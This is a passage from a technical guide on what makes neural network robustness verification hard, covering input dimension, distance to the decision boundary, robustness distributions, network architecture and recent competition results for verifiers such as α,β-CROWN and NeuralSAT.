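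| Input | Varying inputs d | Boxes after halving each range once | √d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five control parameters | 5 | 32 | 2.2 |
| MNIST | 784 | 10²³⁶ | 28 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 10⁹²⁵ | 55 |
| TinyImageNet, 56 pixels a side | 9,408 | 10²⁸³² | 97 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 10⁴⁵³¹³ | 388 |

At equal ε, the drop is therefore about twice as large for a CIFAR-10 image as for an MNIST image. To keep the drop the same as for MNIST, ε would have to be about half as large for CIFAR-10 and about a fourteenth as large for ImageNet.

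A larger drop in the margin makes a proof harder, because less margin remains to cover the relaxation gap. It also makes counterexamples more common, and attacks still work well in high dimensions. A high-dimensional instance may therefore be easy to solve because the network is not robust. The largest inputs in the competition, with 1.2 million values, belong to an aerospace benchmark of six instances, and in 2026 four solvers falsified all six.

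The √d estimate assumes that ‖g‖₂ does not change with image size, but it can. Suppose someone enlarges the MNIST images to 56 by 56 pixels (3,136 inputs) by turning each pixel into a block of four, and adds a first layer that averages each block. Each average can still move by exactly ε, so the minimum margin stays the same. Each pixel has a quarter of the old slope, which leaves ‖g‖₁ unchanged, halves ‖g‖₂ and quadruples d_eff. The problem is unchanged for a solver that splits neurons, but a solver that splits inputs has four times as many ranges to halve. So neither the input dimension nor d_eff can measure difficulty on its own.

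For solvers that split neurons, the input dimension matters mainly because it affects the neurons' bounds. The interval of a first-layer neuron has width 2εΣ|wᵢ|, where ε is the radius and the sum runs over the varying inputs. Each additional varying input widens the interval and may make the neuron unstable. But the width depends on the radius as much as on the number of inputs. With equal weights, five inputs that may each move by 0.4 produce the same width as a thousand that may each move by 0.002.

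The first layer of most image classifiers is convolutional, which limits this effect. With a 3 by 3 filter on a colour image, each neuron depends on 27 inputs, whether the image has 3,072 values or 150,528. A larger image therefore adds neurons without widening the first layer's intervals, though each bound takes more time to compute and more memory to store.

### Large networks with few varying inputs

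If low input dimension makes verification tractable, solvers should be able to verify very large networks when only a few inputs vary. Two benchmarks test this. The first uses generative networks with 500,000 to 68 million parameters. A generator takes a distance and four noise values and generates an image of a road scene with a vehicle at that distance. A second network then estimates the distance from the image. The combined network has only five inputs, because the images, which are up to 64 by 64 pixels, are intermediate values inside it. The property to be verified lets all five inputs vary within small ranges and requires the estimate to stay close to the input distance.

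According to Kaulen and colleagues, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and PyRAT each solved all 21 instances in 2025, proving 9 and finding counterexamples for 12. In 2026 no solver solved all of them. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, a new solver built in two months with an AI coding tool, each solved 20, PyRAT 19 and NeuralSAT 16.

This drop may come from changed instances rather than worse solvers, since the organisers renamed the benchmark in 2026. NeuralSAT went from nine proofs to four, even though both reports list the same software version for it. Unless the listed version is out of date, something other than the solver must have changed.

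The networks in the second benchmark have only two inputs, each ranging from −2 to 2. They are structured as two-level lattices, which combine many linear functions by taking minima and maxima. They have between 17,000 and 67 million parameters, many of them zero. Solvers must decide whether the single output stays above or below a random threshold. Four of them, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT and SobolBox, answered all 32 instances correctly in both years.

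SobolBox only samples the input set, but sampling works well in two dimensions, where 10,000 points form a grid with a spacing of about 0.04 across the whole square. With 784 inputs, a grid with only two values per input would need 2^784 points.

These results fit the idea that networks with fewer inputs are easier to verify, but having only two inputs did not help every solver. In 2025, nnenum and NNV both found all 17 counterexamples in the lattice benchmark, but nnenum proved only one of the 15 properties that held, and NNV proved none. Both solvers propagate sets that they may have to split at each unstable neuron, so a network can be too large for them to verify even when it has only two inputs.

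### Hard instances with few inputs

Other benchmarks have few inputs and small networks but are still hard for many solvers. SAT ReLU, which encodes random 3-SAT formulas, has between 2 and 100 inputs, one for each true-or-false variable. A formula with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with one hidden layer of c + 2v neurons, at most 700. One part of the network checks the clauses, and the other rejects inputs that are not exactly 0 or 1. Half of the 100 formulas have a solution, which the verifier treats as a counterexample.

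| Solver | Proofs in 2025 (of 50) | Counterexamples in 2025 (of 50) | Proofs in 2026 (of 50) | Counterexamples in 2026 (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| NeuralSAT | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| CORA | 50 | 50 | 50 | 49 |
| PyRAT | 9 | 50 | 39 | 50 |
| nnenum | 9 | 35 | 3 | 28 |
| NNV | 2 | 16 | 0 | 50 |

The hard part is proving properties. In 2026, NNV and its successor n2v found all 50 counterexamples but proved nothing, and ACT found all 50 and proved one property. SobolBox gave 33 wrong answers in 2025, but none on the two-input lattices. It did much better in 2026 with a special search for true-or-false inputs, but this mode does not try to report proofs.

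The encoding explains why a small network can be hard to verify. In the NP-completeness proof, each clause neuron computes z = 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃). Each q can be anything from 0 to 1, so z ranges from −2 to 1 and the neuron is unstable from the start. Proving that no solution exists means ruling out every combination of clauses and variables, and bounds on individual neurons give little information about how the clauses and variables interact.

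SAT ReLU shows that an instance with at most 100 inputs can be hard, but it does not show that dimension is irrelevant. Instances with more input variables also have more hidden neurons. And 100 inputs is a lot for a solver that splits inputs, since halving the range of each one produces 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, regions.

A benchmark from control theory avoids this problem. Solvers check whether a neural controller with 6 inputs and 275 parameters keeps a simulated drone stable. In 2026, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 instances, 68 of them with proofs. NNV solved 9 and PyRAT 8, all by counterexample. Their low scores partly reflect the setup, since the time limit averaged only 27 seconds and each property covers a ring-shaped region around the stable point instead of a small box. Still, two solvers finished every instance within the limit, and having only six inputs did not make the instances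 easy for the others.

The aircraft collision-avoidance networks have five inputs and 300 neurons. When the benchmark was new, running times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026 three solvers solved all 186 instances within 116 seconds each. The dimension, the networks and the properties stayed the same, so the whole improvement came from better solvers and hardware.

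### VGG-16 and the number of varying pixels

VGG-16 falls in the hardest category on the guide's scale because it is a large network with many inputs. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 instances in both 2025 and 2026. In 2025, nnenum solved 15, PyRAT 14 and NNV one. In 2026, Vibecheck solved 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT solved 15 each.

How the outcomes depend on the number of varying pixels is clear only for α,β-CROWN:

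| Varying pixels | α,β-CROWN | Other solvers |
|---|---|---|
| One | Solved in both years | Totals of 1 to 16 out of 18, not broken down by pixel count |
| Several | Solved in both years | The same |
| All | Solved in both years | The same |

The totals for the other solvers do not show whether the instances they missed were the ones with the most varying pixels.

Counting the VGG-16 instances that change only a few pixels as successes with 150,528 dimensions would be misleading, because they are low-dimensional problems in a very large network, like the instances with generative networks. If the gradient is spread evenly, changing one input from black to white lowers the margin as much as changing all 150,528 by 1/590 of a brightness step. The instances in which every input varies do test high dimension. They show that it does not rule out a proof, but not that such proofs are common, because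 there are few of these instances, they concern one network, and a small enough radius can make almost any correctly classified image easy to verify.

In 2025, four solvers each falsified one instance, but in 2026 no solver falsified any, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18. The instances may have changed between the rounds, because a random seed chooses the pixels. If they didn't, the stricter rule for counterexamples may explain the difference.

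Solvers that ran on both VGG-16 and the SAT ReLU logic problems allow a direct comparison. In 2025 PyRAT solved 78% of the VGG-16 instances and 59% of the logic problems, and nnenum solved 83% and 44%, so both did better on the benchmark with 150,528 inputs than on the one with at most 100. In 2026, however, PyRAT did better on the logic problems, solving 89% of them and 83% of the VGG-16 instances. The VGG-16 instances also had a much longer time limit, about 20 minutes each, compared with 100 seconds for the logic problems in 2026.

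SuperSimple runs only an attack and linear bounds, so its results allow a comparison without splitting. In 2026 it solved 15 of 60 instances on an aircraft-taxiing controller with 4 inputs, 92 of 186 on the collision-avoidance networks with 5 inputs, and 149 of 150 on malware classifiers with about 4,000. The solved share rose with input dimension, which is the opposite of what the guide's ratings would predict. However, these benchmarks also differ in many other ways. For example, the collision-avoidance properties cover whole regions of the input space rather than a small neighbourhood of one sample. This helps explain the result, because a wide range for a few inputs can leave the bounds looser than a narrow range for thousands. α,β-CROWN's results also ran against the ratings, with a higher solved share on TinyImageNet than on CIFAR-100 in both years.

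SuperSimple, however, solved none of the VGG-16 instances. It ran on a machine without a graphics card, where each bound on a network that large takes a lot of computation. A large input and network can therefore use up the available time or memory before the search begins, even on an instance that would need little searching.

### Gradient spread and timeouts

Troxell and colleagues looked for a link between d_eff and timeouts on 225 instances of their own and 120 from two older benchmarks. They found that the effect of the share of unstable neurons on the timeout rate depended on d_eff, and was small when d_eff was small. A plausible reason is that a solver can settle many unstable neurons at once if they all depend on the same few inputs.

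The clearest example is a group of seven instances from a benchmark of convolutional networks. All seven had d_eff above 1,000, more than twice the highest value in a set of fully connected MNIST networks, and at most two of the five solvers verified each one. This supports a link between d_eff and difficulty but cannot isolate the effect of d_eff, because the seven instances also differ from the MNIST set in network type and image size. An MNIST image has only 784 inputs, so a d_eff above 1,000 requires a larger image.

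A low d_eff does not guarantee an easy instance either. Troxell and colleagues built a family of networks whose margin is lowest at a corner of the box. The sampled gradients gave a d_eff close to 0 because the samples missed the sharp fall in that corner, but solvers slowed down or timed out as the interval bounds grew looser. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and PyRAT each got 19 of the 22 instances right, and Marabou got 12.

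d_eff is most useful for choosing how to split. If it is 3 on an instance with 784 varying inputs, input splits on the few dominant pixels may be worth trying. If it is 500, no small set of pixels is likely to be enough, and the solver should probably split neurons. The pixels with the steepest gradients may not be the ones that cause the loosest bounds, so a short trial run is a better guide than d_eff alone.

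### What theory says when the dimension is fixed

A low input dimension limits how many combinations of neuron states can occur. Each of n neurons in a single hidden layer switches state along a flat boundary in the input space: a line if there are two inputs, a plane if there are three. With d inputs, n such boundaries create at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

regions, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. A layer of 1,000 neurons has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations of states on paper, or about 10³⁰¹. With two inputs, at most 500,501 of them can occur. With five inputs, the limit is about 8 × 10¹².

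Once d reaches n, the formula gives 2ⁿ, and adding inputs doesn't change the result. The same holds inside an ε-box if n counts only the unstable neurons and d only the varying inputs. An instance with 500 unstable neurons in one hidden layer has the same upper bound, 2⁵⁰⁰, whether 784 or 150,528 inputs vary. Going from 2 inputs to 20 can therefore affect the worst case much more than going from MNIST to ImageNet, if the number of unstable neurons stays the same.

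For a fixed d and a fixed number of layers, the number of regions grows only as a power of n, so a solver could enumerate them all in polynomial time. But d appears in the exponent. For n = 1,000, a running time of about nᵈ is a million steps when d = 2 and 10¹⁵ steps when d = 5.

In parameterized complexity, the branch of theory that studies such cases, the question is whether d can be moved out of the exponent of n. For example, an algorithm with running time 2ᵈ × n³ would need only about 3 × 10¹⁰ steps for d = 5 and n = 1,000. A problem is called fixed-parameter tractable if some algorithm solves it in time of this form, where 2ᵈ can be replaced by any function of d and n³ by any fixed power of the problem's size.

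Froese and colleagues show that verification is very unlikely to be fixed-parameter tractable in d. They prove that deciding whether a network with one hidden layer ever has a positive output is W[1]-hard with respect to the input dimension. W[1]-hardness plays a similar role to NP-hardness. A fixed-parameter algorithm for one W[1]-hard problem would give one for a large class of problems that have no known fixed-parameter algorithm. If the exponential time hypothesis holds, meaning that 3-SAT has no algorithm substantially faster than exponential, then enumerating the regions is essentially the best general method, and the exponent must grow roughly in proportion to d in the worst case.

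A fixed dimension also gives no protection if the number of layers grows. Consider a network with one input between 0 and 1, in which every layer computes

t(x) = 2 max(0, x) − 4 max(0, x − ½).

This function rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, so each layer folds the interval in half and doubles the number of straight pieces. With 30 layers, the network has only 60 neurons, but its output has 2³⁰ pieces, or about a billion.

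The collision-avoidance networks show how far these limits are from practice. They have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, for which the general estimate allows about 50³⁰, or 10⁵¹, regions. That is far fewer than the 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) on/off combinations of 300 neurons, but still too many to enumerate. Solvers now finish these instances in minutes or less because one good bound can settle an enormous number of regions at once. How often that happens depends largely on the size of the margin.

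## Judging how close and how complex the decision boundary is

The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the margin is zero. An image's critical radius is its distance from this boundary, the smallest radius at which the network can misclassify it. An instance is usually hardest to verify when ε is just below the critical radius, but difficulty also depends on how the margin varies inside the box.

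### Why difficulty peaks near the critical radius

The two-neuron network from the earlier sections shows the pattern when the box stays centred at (0, 0) but has radius ε instead of 1. The true minimum margin is 2.5 − 2ε, which reaches zero at the critical radius, 1.25. Repeating the earlier calculations gives a lower bound of 2.5 − 4ε from intervals and 2.5 − 3ε from linear bounds.

| ε | True minimum margin | Interval bound | Linear bound | What settles the instance |
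|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Interval bounds |
| 0.75 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.25 | Linear bounds |
| 1.2 | 0.1 | −2.3 | −1.1 | Splitting |
| 1.3 | −0.1 | −2.7 | −1.4 | An attack |

Linear bounds are enough for verification up to a radius ε of about 0.83. Between 0.83 and 1.25, the solver has to split. At ε = 1.3, counterexamples fill only about 2% of the square, but gradient descent finds one from three quarters of starting points.

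In this small network, five subproblems are enough for any ε up to 1.25. In a large network, the number of subproblems usually grows as ε approaches the critical radius, because the solver must reduce the relaxation gap in every subproblem below a margin that shrinks to zero.

Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, found this pattern on CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign networks, and they attribute the many unfinished queries to radii near the point where safe becomes unsafe. Maleki and Adibi (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, measured running times on MNIST networks with one hidden layer of 500 neurons. They ran a fast linear method first and a slower, tighter one if that failed. For one of the networks, the average time was highest at intermediate radii such as 0.15 and lower at 0.25. Both methods are incomplete, so they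 can fail to verify robust images, and the run stops at the first rival class it cannot rule out. Part of the drop at 0.25 may therefore come from stopping early on such images.

A benchmark that uses one ε for all images mixes easy and hard instances. Verifiers quickly prove robustness for images whose critical radius is much larger than ε and quickly find counterexamples for those whose critical radius is much smaller. They tend to time out on images whose critical radius is close to ε, so changing ε changes which images are hard.

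### Bracketing a critical radius

A proof at one radius also holds at every smaller radius, and a counterexample also holds at every larger one. A binary search can therefore find the critical radius by repeatedly testing the midpoint of the remaining range.

The following example is invented. The allowed radii are whole steps of 1/255, and each query has a limit of one hour.

| Query | Radius | Answer | Time | What is known about the critical radius |
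|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8/255 | Falsified | 4 s | At most 8/255 |
| 2 | 4/255 | Verified | 20 s | Between 4/255 and 8/255 |
| 3 | 6/255 | Unsolved | 3,600 s | Between 4/255 and 8/255 |
| 4 | 5/255 | Verified | 900 s | Between 5/255 and 8/255 |
| 5 | 7/255 | Falsified | 60 s | Between 5/255 and 7/255 |

The timeout at 6/255 does not show whether that radius is above or below the critical radius, so the search has to continue on both sides. This leaves an interval two steps wide instead of one. A report can list 5/255 as a radius proved safe, but not as the critical radius. If the critical radius is very close to 6/255, queries at 5.5/255 and 6.5/255 may narrow the interval with less compute than a longer run at 6/255.

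Bosman and colleagues record the lower end of the interval as a conservative estimate and call the interval's width the verification gap. They call a timeout or error inside the interval a "critical termination". They define the critical radius as the largest safe radius rather than the smallest unsafe one, but the two differ only at the boundary.

The search can also run several queries at once, canceling the query at a smaller radius if a larger one is found to be safe. On 12 MNIST networks, running two queries at a time cut the average time per image from 9,781 to 6,717 seconds. Running eight at a time cut it to 4,433 seconds, but used 2.7 times as much processor time as running one at a time.

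Methods that need less computation can supply the starting interval for the distance to the decision boundary, since an attack gives an upper limit and a bound computed without splitting gives a lower one. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) computed lower limits with three linear relaxations of increasing tightness, on ten images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. Even the tightest relaxation left a substantial gap to the attack's upper limit, and closing such a gap takes a complete verifier.

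*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always estimate the safe radius to within a factor of about ln n, where n is the number of neurons. For 1,000 neurons, this factor is about 7. The theorem applies when a change is measured by the sum of the changes to all inputs rather than by the largest, and like NP-completeness, it concerns the worst case.

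The data limit the range of radii worth searching. According to Maleki and Adibi, the distance between training images of different classes can be as small as about 0.737 on MNIST and 0.212 on CIFAR-10. If a network classifies both images of such a pair correctly, at least one of them has a critical radius of no more than half that distance, or about 0.37 for MNIST and 0.11 for CIFAR-10, because the image midway between them can have only one label. The same ε is therefore a much larger fraction of this limit on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST.

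### How critical radii vary between images and networks

Bosman and colleagues call the spread of such radii over many images a robustness distribution. Their 12 MNIST networks were fully connected, had between about 100 and 3,000 neurons, and were not specially trained for robustness. For each network, they took the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images, dropped any that the network misclassified, and searched 200 radii from 0.001 to 0.399. Each query ran on one processor core for up to an hour. Only 61 of the 2,301 searches (2.6%) had a critical termination, so most estimates are accurate to one step of 0.002.

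On the training images, the average safe radius ranged from 0.030 to 0.073 depending on the network. The radius varied even more from image to image. For the network with the highest average, one image had a safe radius of only 0.005.

This variation can reverse a comparison between networks, so testing at a single radius doesn't establish which network is more robust in general. At ε = 0.012, one network was robust on 100% of its correctly classified training images and another on 93%. At ε = 0.04, the first was robust on 49% and the second on 66%.

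For 11 of the 12 networks, the radii were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms follow a bell curve and a few images have much larger radii than the rest. This is weak evidence for that exact shape. When Bosman and colleagues repeated the test with 400 images for some of the networks, it rejected the log-normal fit. They attribute the rejection to the test being too strict for large samples of rounded values. They found no significant difference between the radii of training and test images.

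An image that is close to the boundary for one network may not be close for another. The average rank correlation between pairs of networks was 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images, where 1 means both networks order the images by distance to the boundary in the same way. The correlation for individual pairs ranged from 0.13 to 0.82, and networks with similar architectures tended to agree more.

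*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports that certified robustness varies greatly with the random seed used in training. A critical radius measured on one network should therefore not be reused for a retrained copy.

Bosman, Münz and colleagues found in 2024 that the distributions for MNIST classifiers differed significantly between image classes in most cases, so a pilot sample should include images from every class.

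### Adversarial training and the cost of precision

Adversarial training adds attacked images to the training data. Bosman and colleagues retrained two of their MNIST networks this way, using a one-step attack and projected gradient descent. For the less robust network, the average safe radius on training images rose from 0.030 to 0.188 with the one-step attack and 0.270 with projected gradient descent. But timeouts rose from 3 to 209 with the one-step attack and 178 with projected gradient descent, and the average time per image rose from about 1 hour to about 5 hours.

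These results are compatible because moving the boundary further away can make a proof easier at a fixed small ε, but a search for the critical radius always ends up close to the boundary. After retraining, the boxes tested there are six to nine times as wide, which probably makes more neurons unstable. However, after DiffAI training, which includes computed bounds in the training objective, one of the convolutional MNIST networks had fewer timeouts (156, down from 484) and a slightly larger average safe radius.

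The searches were much less precise on CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. The table gives results for test images, with shares of images in the last two columns. "Projected" means adversarial training with projected gradient descent.

| Network | Training | Average safe radius | Average gap | Critical termination | No query solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | Standard | 0.031 | 0.002 | 5% | 0% |
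| | Projected | 0.268 | 0.003 | 35% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | Standard | 0.002 | 0.008 | 44% | 30% |
| | Projected | 0.006 | 0.023 | 30% | 62% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | Standard | 0.000 | 0.007 | 39% | 22% |
| | Projected | 0.010 | 0.046 | 51% | 47% |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | Standard | 0.007 | 0.010 | 63% | 0% |
| | Projected | 0.015 | 0.029 | 85% | 0% |

The gap is small compared with the radius for MNIST, but larger than the radius for every CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign network in the table. The search's step size of 1/255, or about 0.004, was also too coarse for some of these networks, because the standard CIFAR-10 networks had average safe radii of 0.002 or less.

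The datasets in the table are hard to compare directly because the solvers, hardware and network sizes also differ. The results for the MNIST network come from an older branch-and-bound solver running on CPUs, and the others from α,β-CROWN on GPUs with 11 GB of memory.

A longer time limit would not have fixed all the gaps either. The fully connected traffic-sign networks had 3,648 timeouts and no errors, while the convolutional ones had no timeouts and 6,852 errors. For CIFAR-10, Bosman and colleagues' per-network counts add up to 871 timeouts and about 45,900 errors. They name lack of memory as the other main reason for unfinished queries, and extra time doesn't help with that.

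### Measuring closeness and complexity

An instance can be easy to verify even when the decision boundary is very close. If no neuron can switch state inside the box, every class score is linear there and the linear bounds are exact, so a solver can prove robustness almost up to the critical radius without splitting. But an instance with thousands of unstable neurons may be hard even at half the critical radius, if the relaxation gap is larger than the margin. Troxell and colleagues therefore estimate closeness and complexity separately, as two parts of a wider difficulty profile.

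Their measure of closeness is the sampled minimum margin,

M = min μ(xᵢ), over sampled points x₁, …, x_N in the ε-box.

Some points are sampled uniformly and others with a bias towards the edge of the box. If M, the smallest margin among the samples, is negative, at least one of them is a counterexample. A small positive M suggests a nearby boundary, but M can never be lower than the true minimum over the box and is often far above it.

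Random sampling can greatly underestimate the worst drop in the margin for images. If the margin is linear and depends equally on all 784 pixels of an MNIST image, most of the changes in a uniform random sample cancel out. The margin then falls by more than 8% of the worst possible drop in only about one sample in 30,000. Sampling only corners of the box raises the 8% to about 14%. An attack finds the worst point of a linear margin immediately, so it makes sense to take the lowest margin from an attack as well as from the samples.

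M also depends on the scale of the scores, so multiplying them all by 10 multiplies M by 10 without moving the boundary. Dividing the margin at the image by ‖g‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the entries in the margin's gradient, gives a rough distance to the boundary in pixel units. This estimate ignores any change in the gradient between the image and the boundary.

For complexity, they count how many different linear behaviours the margin shows in the box. At each sampled point, they compute the gradient of the margin and divide it by L, the largest value of ‖g‖₁ anywhere in the box. They then round every entry to a grid of width τ and count the distinct results:

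A_τ = log(number of distinct rounded gradients).

The two-neuron example with ε = 1 has four different gradients, one for each combination of neuron states. L is 2, and with τ = 0.1 the four gradients stay distinct after rounding. A_τ is therefore log 4, or about 1.39. If the margin were linear throughout the box, A_τ would be 0.

The theoretical quantity behind A_τ is the smallest number of pieces into which one can cut the box so that the margin is almost linear on each. For smooth networks, Troxell and colleagues prove that the logarithm of this number is at most about

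d log(1 + √(2βε/(Lτ))),

where d is the number of inputs and β limits how fast the gradient can change. More inputs therefore allow more complexity, but the formula is only an upper limit, and a margin with a constant gradient needs one piece whatever the value of d.

A_τ also has limitations. With N samples it cannot exceed log N, which is 6.9 for 1,000 samples, even if the box contains billions of linear regions. It also counts regions where the margin is large and the solver needs little computation. Like the effective gradient dimension, it can miss a small region where the margin falls steeply. For example, it was 0 for the networks whose lowest margin is at a corner of the box.

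High input dimension also causes a problem, because a gradient spread evenly over 784 pixels has entries of only about 0.0013 after division by L. With τ = 0.01, all of these entries round to zero, so very different gradients look the same. A low A_τ on an image is informative only if τ is small compared with the typical entry.

### Varying closeness and complexity separately

Troxell and colleagues also built instances in which they could vary the distance to the boundary and the boundary's shape independently. These networks have one hidden layer whose activation function raises its input to a fixed power, so the margin is a polynomial. A higher-degree polynomial allows a more complicated boundary.

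To build an instance, they find a point on the boundary by solving the polynomial along a random line. They then move every input by 0.02 in the direction that raises the margin and use that point as the centre of the box. The radius is 0.02 − δ, where the buffer δ is the distance left between the box and the known boundary point. Another part of the boundary might still cross the box, so they search for a crossing from 50 random starting points and discard the instance if they find one. These labels are less certain than those of their other instances because a failed search doesn't prove that there is no crossing.

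The experiments used α,β-CROWN on five instances per setting, with a time limit of 300 seconds. They changed one feature at a time from a baseline with 100 inputs, 100 hidden neurons, degree 10 and δ = 0.005.

| Feature | Values tested | Proofs out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 50, 100, 200, 300 | 5 at every value |
| Hidden neurons | 50, 100, 200, 300, 500 | 5 at every value |
| Degree | Even numbers from 2 to 16 | 5 at every value |
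| | 18, 20, 22 | 4, 3, 2 |
| Buffer δ | 0.005, 0.001, 0.0001 | 5, 4, 1 |

Multiplying the number of inputs by six made no difference, but a closer or potentially more complicated boundary caused timeouts. Successful proofs took less than 10 seconds on average in every setting, so a short running time on one instance does not guarantee that a slightly harder one will finish. These samples are small, and even the largest of these networks has fewer inputs than an MNIST image has pixels.

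A second set of 22 instances suggests that degree is not the only factor. At δ = 0.005, α,β-CROWN proved all 12 instances with an even degree, up to 22, but timed out on all four with an odd degree, from 17 to 21. NeuralSAT also timed out on those four. The way the solvers handle odd powers may have contributed to the timeouts.

### Instances just below the exact critical radius

Troxell and colleagues used mixed-integer programming to compute the exact critical radius for small ReLU networks, then set ε to a fraction of that radius, from 0.5 to 0.9999. The networks had 50 inputs, 5 classes and two hidden layers of 5 to 100 neurons. Every instance is robust because ε is below the critical radius, so any counterexample a solver reports must be false.

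At 0.999 of the exact critical radius, several solvers reported such counterexamples. If the critical radius were 0.05 and the margin fell by 1 for each unit of radius, the margin remaining at that point would be only 0.00005. A solver that accepts an error of 0.0001 in the scores could then report a safe input as a violation. The competition's 2026 rules allow a tolerance of this size.

Across all 225 of Troxell and colleagues' robust instances, Marabou returned 5 false counterexamples, NeuralSAT 2 and nnenum 1, while α,β-CROWN and PyRAT returned none. Troxell and colleagues attribute many of these errors to numerical tolerances. The optimiser that computes the "exact" radius also works in floating point, so labels at 0.9999 of that radius are reliable only if the optimiser's error is smaller than the remaining 0.01% of the radius. An answer this close to the boundary is worth checking by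 recomputing the scores at higher precision.

### What more classes add

A proof must establish one inequality for each rival class, while a counterexample needs only one rival to match the correct class's score. Adding a class without changing the existing scores can therefore lower the critical radius but not raise it.

The extra time depends on the solver. Maleki and Adibi tested a method based on semidefinite programming, a relaxation that is tighter than linear bounds but much slower. It solves a separate problem for each rival class, and each problem takes about 35 minutes. An MNIST image has nine rivals, so it takes more than five hours. At the same rate, a traffic sign with 42 rivals would take about a day, and an ImageNet picture with 999 would take more than three weeks.

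Solvers that use linear bounds can avoid most of this repetition, because they can reuse the bounds on the hidden neurons for every rival and repeat only the last step. They can also drop a rival as soon as its bound is positive. For one image of a 3, the semidefinite method proved a margin of at least 0.89 over class 6 but only 0.43 over class 5. With a larger ε or a looser method, class 5 would be among the first to need more computation. The number of rivals left after the first bounds therefore predicts the total computation better than the number of classes does.

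Multiple classes also create room for programming errors. When Troxell and colleagues set the radius above the exact critical value, so that a counterexample had to exist, one solver still reported some instances as verified. Its mixed-integer stage checked the rival classes one by one but returned only the last result, so it wrongly reported an instance as verified when an earlier rival could win but the last could not. The developers have since fixed the error.

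## Judging the network's architecture and training

A solver can take very different amounts of time to verify two networks that compute the same scores for every image. The margin and the critical radius depend only on the scores, but a solver works with bounds on individual neurons, which depend on how the network computes those scores. The architecture determines how many operations need a relaxation, and the trained weights largely determine how loose each relaxation is.

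### Width and depth

Widening a layer adds neurons that may be unstable and also loosens the bounds of the next layer. If each value entering a neuron can move by r in either direction, the interval for the weighted sum extends r Σ|wᵢ| on each side of its center. Networks usually start training with weights of about 1/√n, where n is the number of incoming values, so Σ|wᵢ| is about √n, or 16 for 256 inputs and 32 for 1,024. Beyond the first layer, much of the interval's width is overestimation, because the incoming values depend on the same pixels and so can't vary independently.

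Each additional layer can multiply the interval widths again. If Σ|wᵢ| is 3 in every layer, the intervals can be 3⁶, or 729, times as wide after six layers. Wider intervals are more likely to span zero, so later layers tend to have more unstable neurons, each with its own relaxation error.

Depth does little to hinder verification if the layers shrink changes. Troxell and colleagues built 50 instances from convolutional networks in which each of D layers multiplies the size of any change by at most λ, with λ below 1. A change of size r is therefore at most λᴰr after these layers. All five solvers they tested proved all 50 instances, although the average time ranged from 2 seconds for nnenum to 232 seconds for NeuralSAT.

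In another of their constructions, the first layers replace each input x with

t + max(0, a − x) + max(0, x − b),

where a is no higher than the input's lower limit and b is no lower than its upper limit. The result is t for every allowed x, so the rest of the network always receives the same values, however large it is. Four solvers proved all five of these instances in less than six seconds on average. The fifth, nnenum, could not process the networks.

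### Convolutions, residual connections and pooling

A convolutional layer reuses a few weights at many positions. Sixteen 3 by 3 filters on a CIFAR-10 image have 448 parameters but produce 16,384 neurons. A fully connected layer of 256 neurons on the same image has 786,688 parameters. The parameter count can therefore be far higher or far lower than the number of ReLUs.

A residual connection adds a block's input to its output, giving x + F(x). Interval bounds treat the two terms as independent. If x ranges from −1 to 1 and F(x) = −x/2, the sum ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, but interval arithmetic gives −1.5 to 1.5. Linear bounds avoid this error because they express both terms as functions of the same x, and they lose precision only at the ReLUs inside F. Verifiers also differ in their support for residual connections. According to Ladner and colleagues, nnenum gained partial support only in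 2026.

Max pooling keeps the largest value in a small group, usually of four. Since max(a, b) = b + max(0, a − b), a group of four is equivalent to three extra ReLUs. The group causes no relaxation error if the lower bound of one value exceeds the upper bounds of the others, because that value is then always the largest. Average pooling is linear, so it never needs a relaxation. Some networks use activations that are harder to bound than a ReLU, such as the sign function in the binarized traffic-sign networks, which jumps from −1 to 1.

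### Attention

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers. Its attention layers let the patches exchange information. From each patch i, the layer computes three lists, a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, and then combines them:

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ·kⱼ / √m,
aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(sᵢₗ),
oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ.

Here m is the length of a query. The middle formula, softmax, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The query and the key both change with the image, so each score is a sum of products of two uncertain numbers. The last formula multiplies uncertain weights by uncertain values.

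The two lines that enclose a ReLU don't apply to a product, which needs planes above and below it. If x is at least lₓ and y is at least l_y, then (x − lₓ)(y − l_y) cannot be negative, and therefore

xy ≥ l_y x + lₓ y − lₓ l_y.

When x and y both range from −1 to 1, one lower bound on their product is xy ≥ −x − y − 1. At x = y = 1, the bound is −3, while the true product is 1. Halving both ranges reduces the largest error to a quarter of its size. The exponential and division in softmax need their own bounds.

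Splitting is also less effective here. Fixing a ReLU's state removes its error, but splitting the range of a product only shrinks the error. No finite number of splits therefore makes the whole problem linear. α,β-CROWN uses GenBaB, an extension of branch and bound, for such functions.

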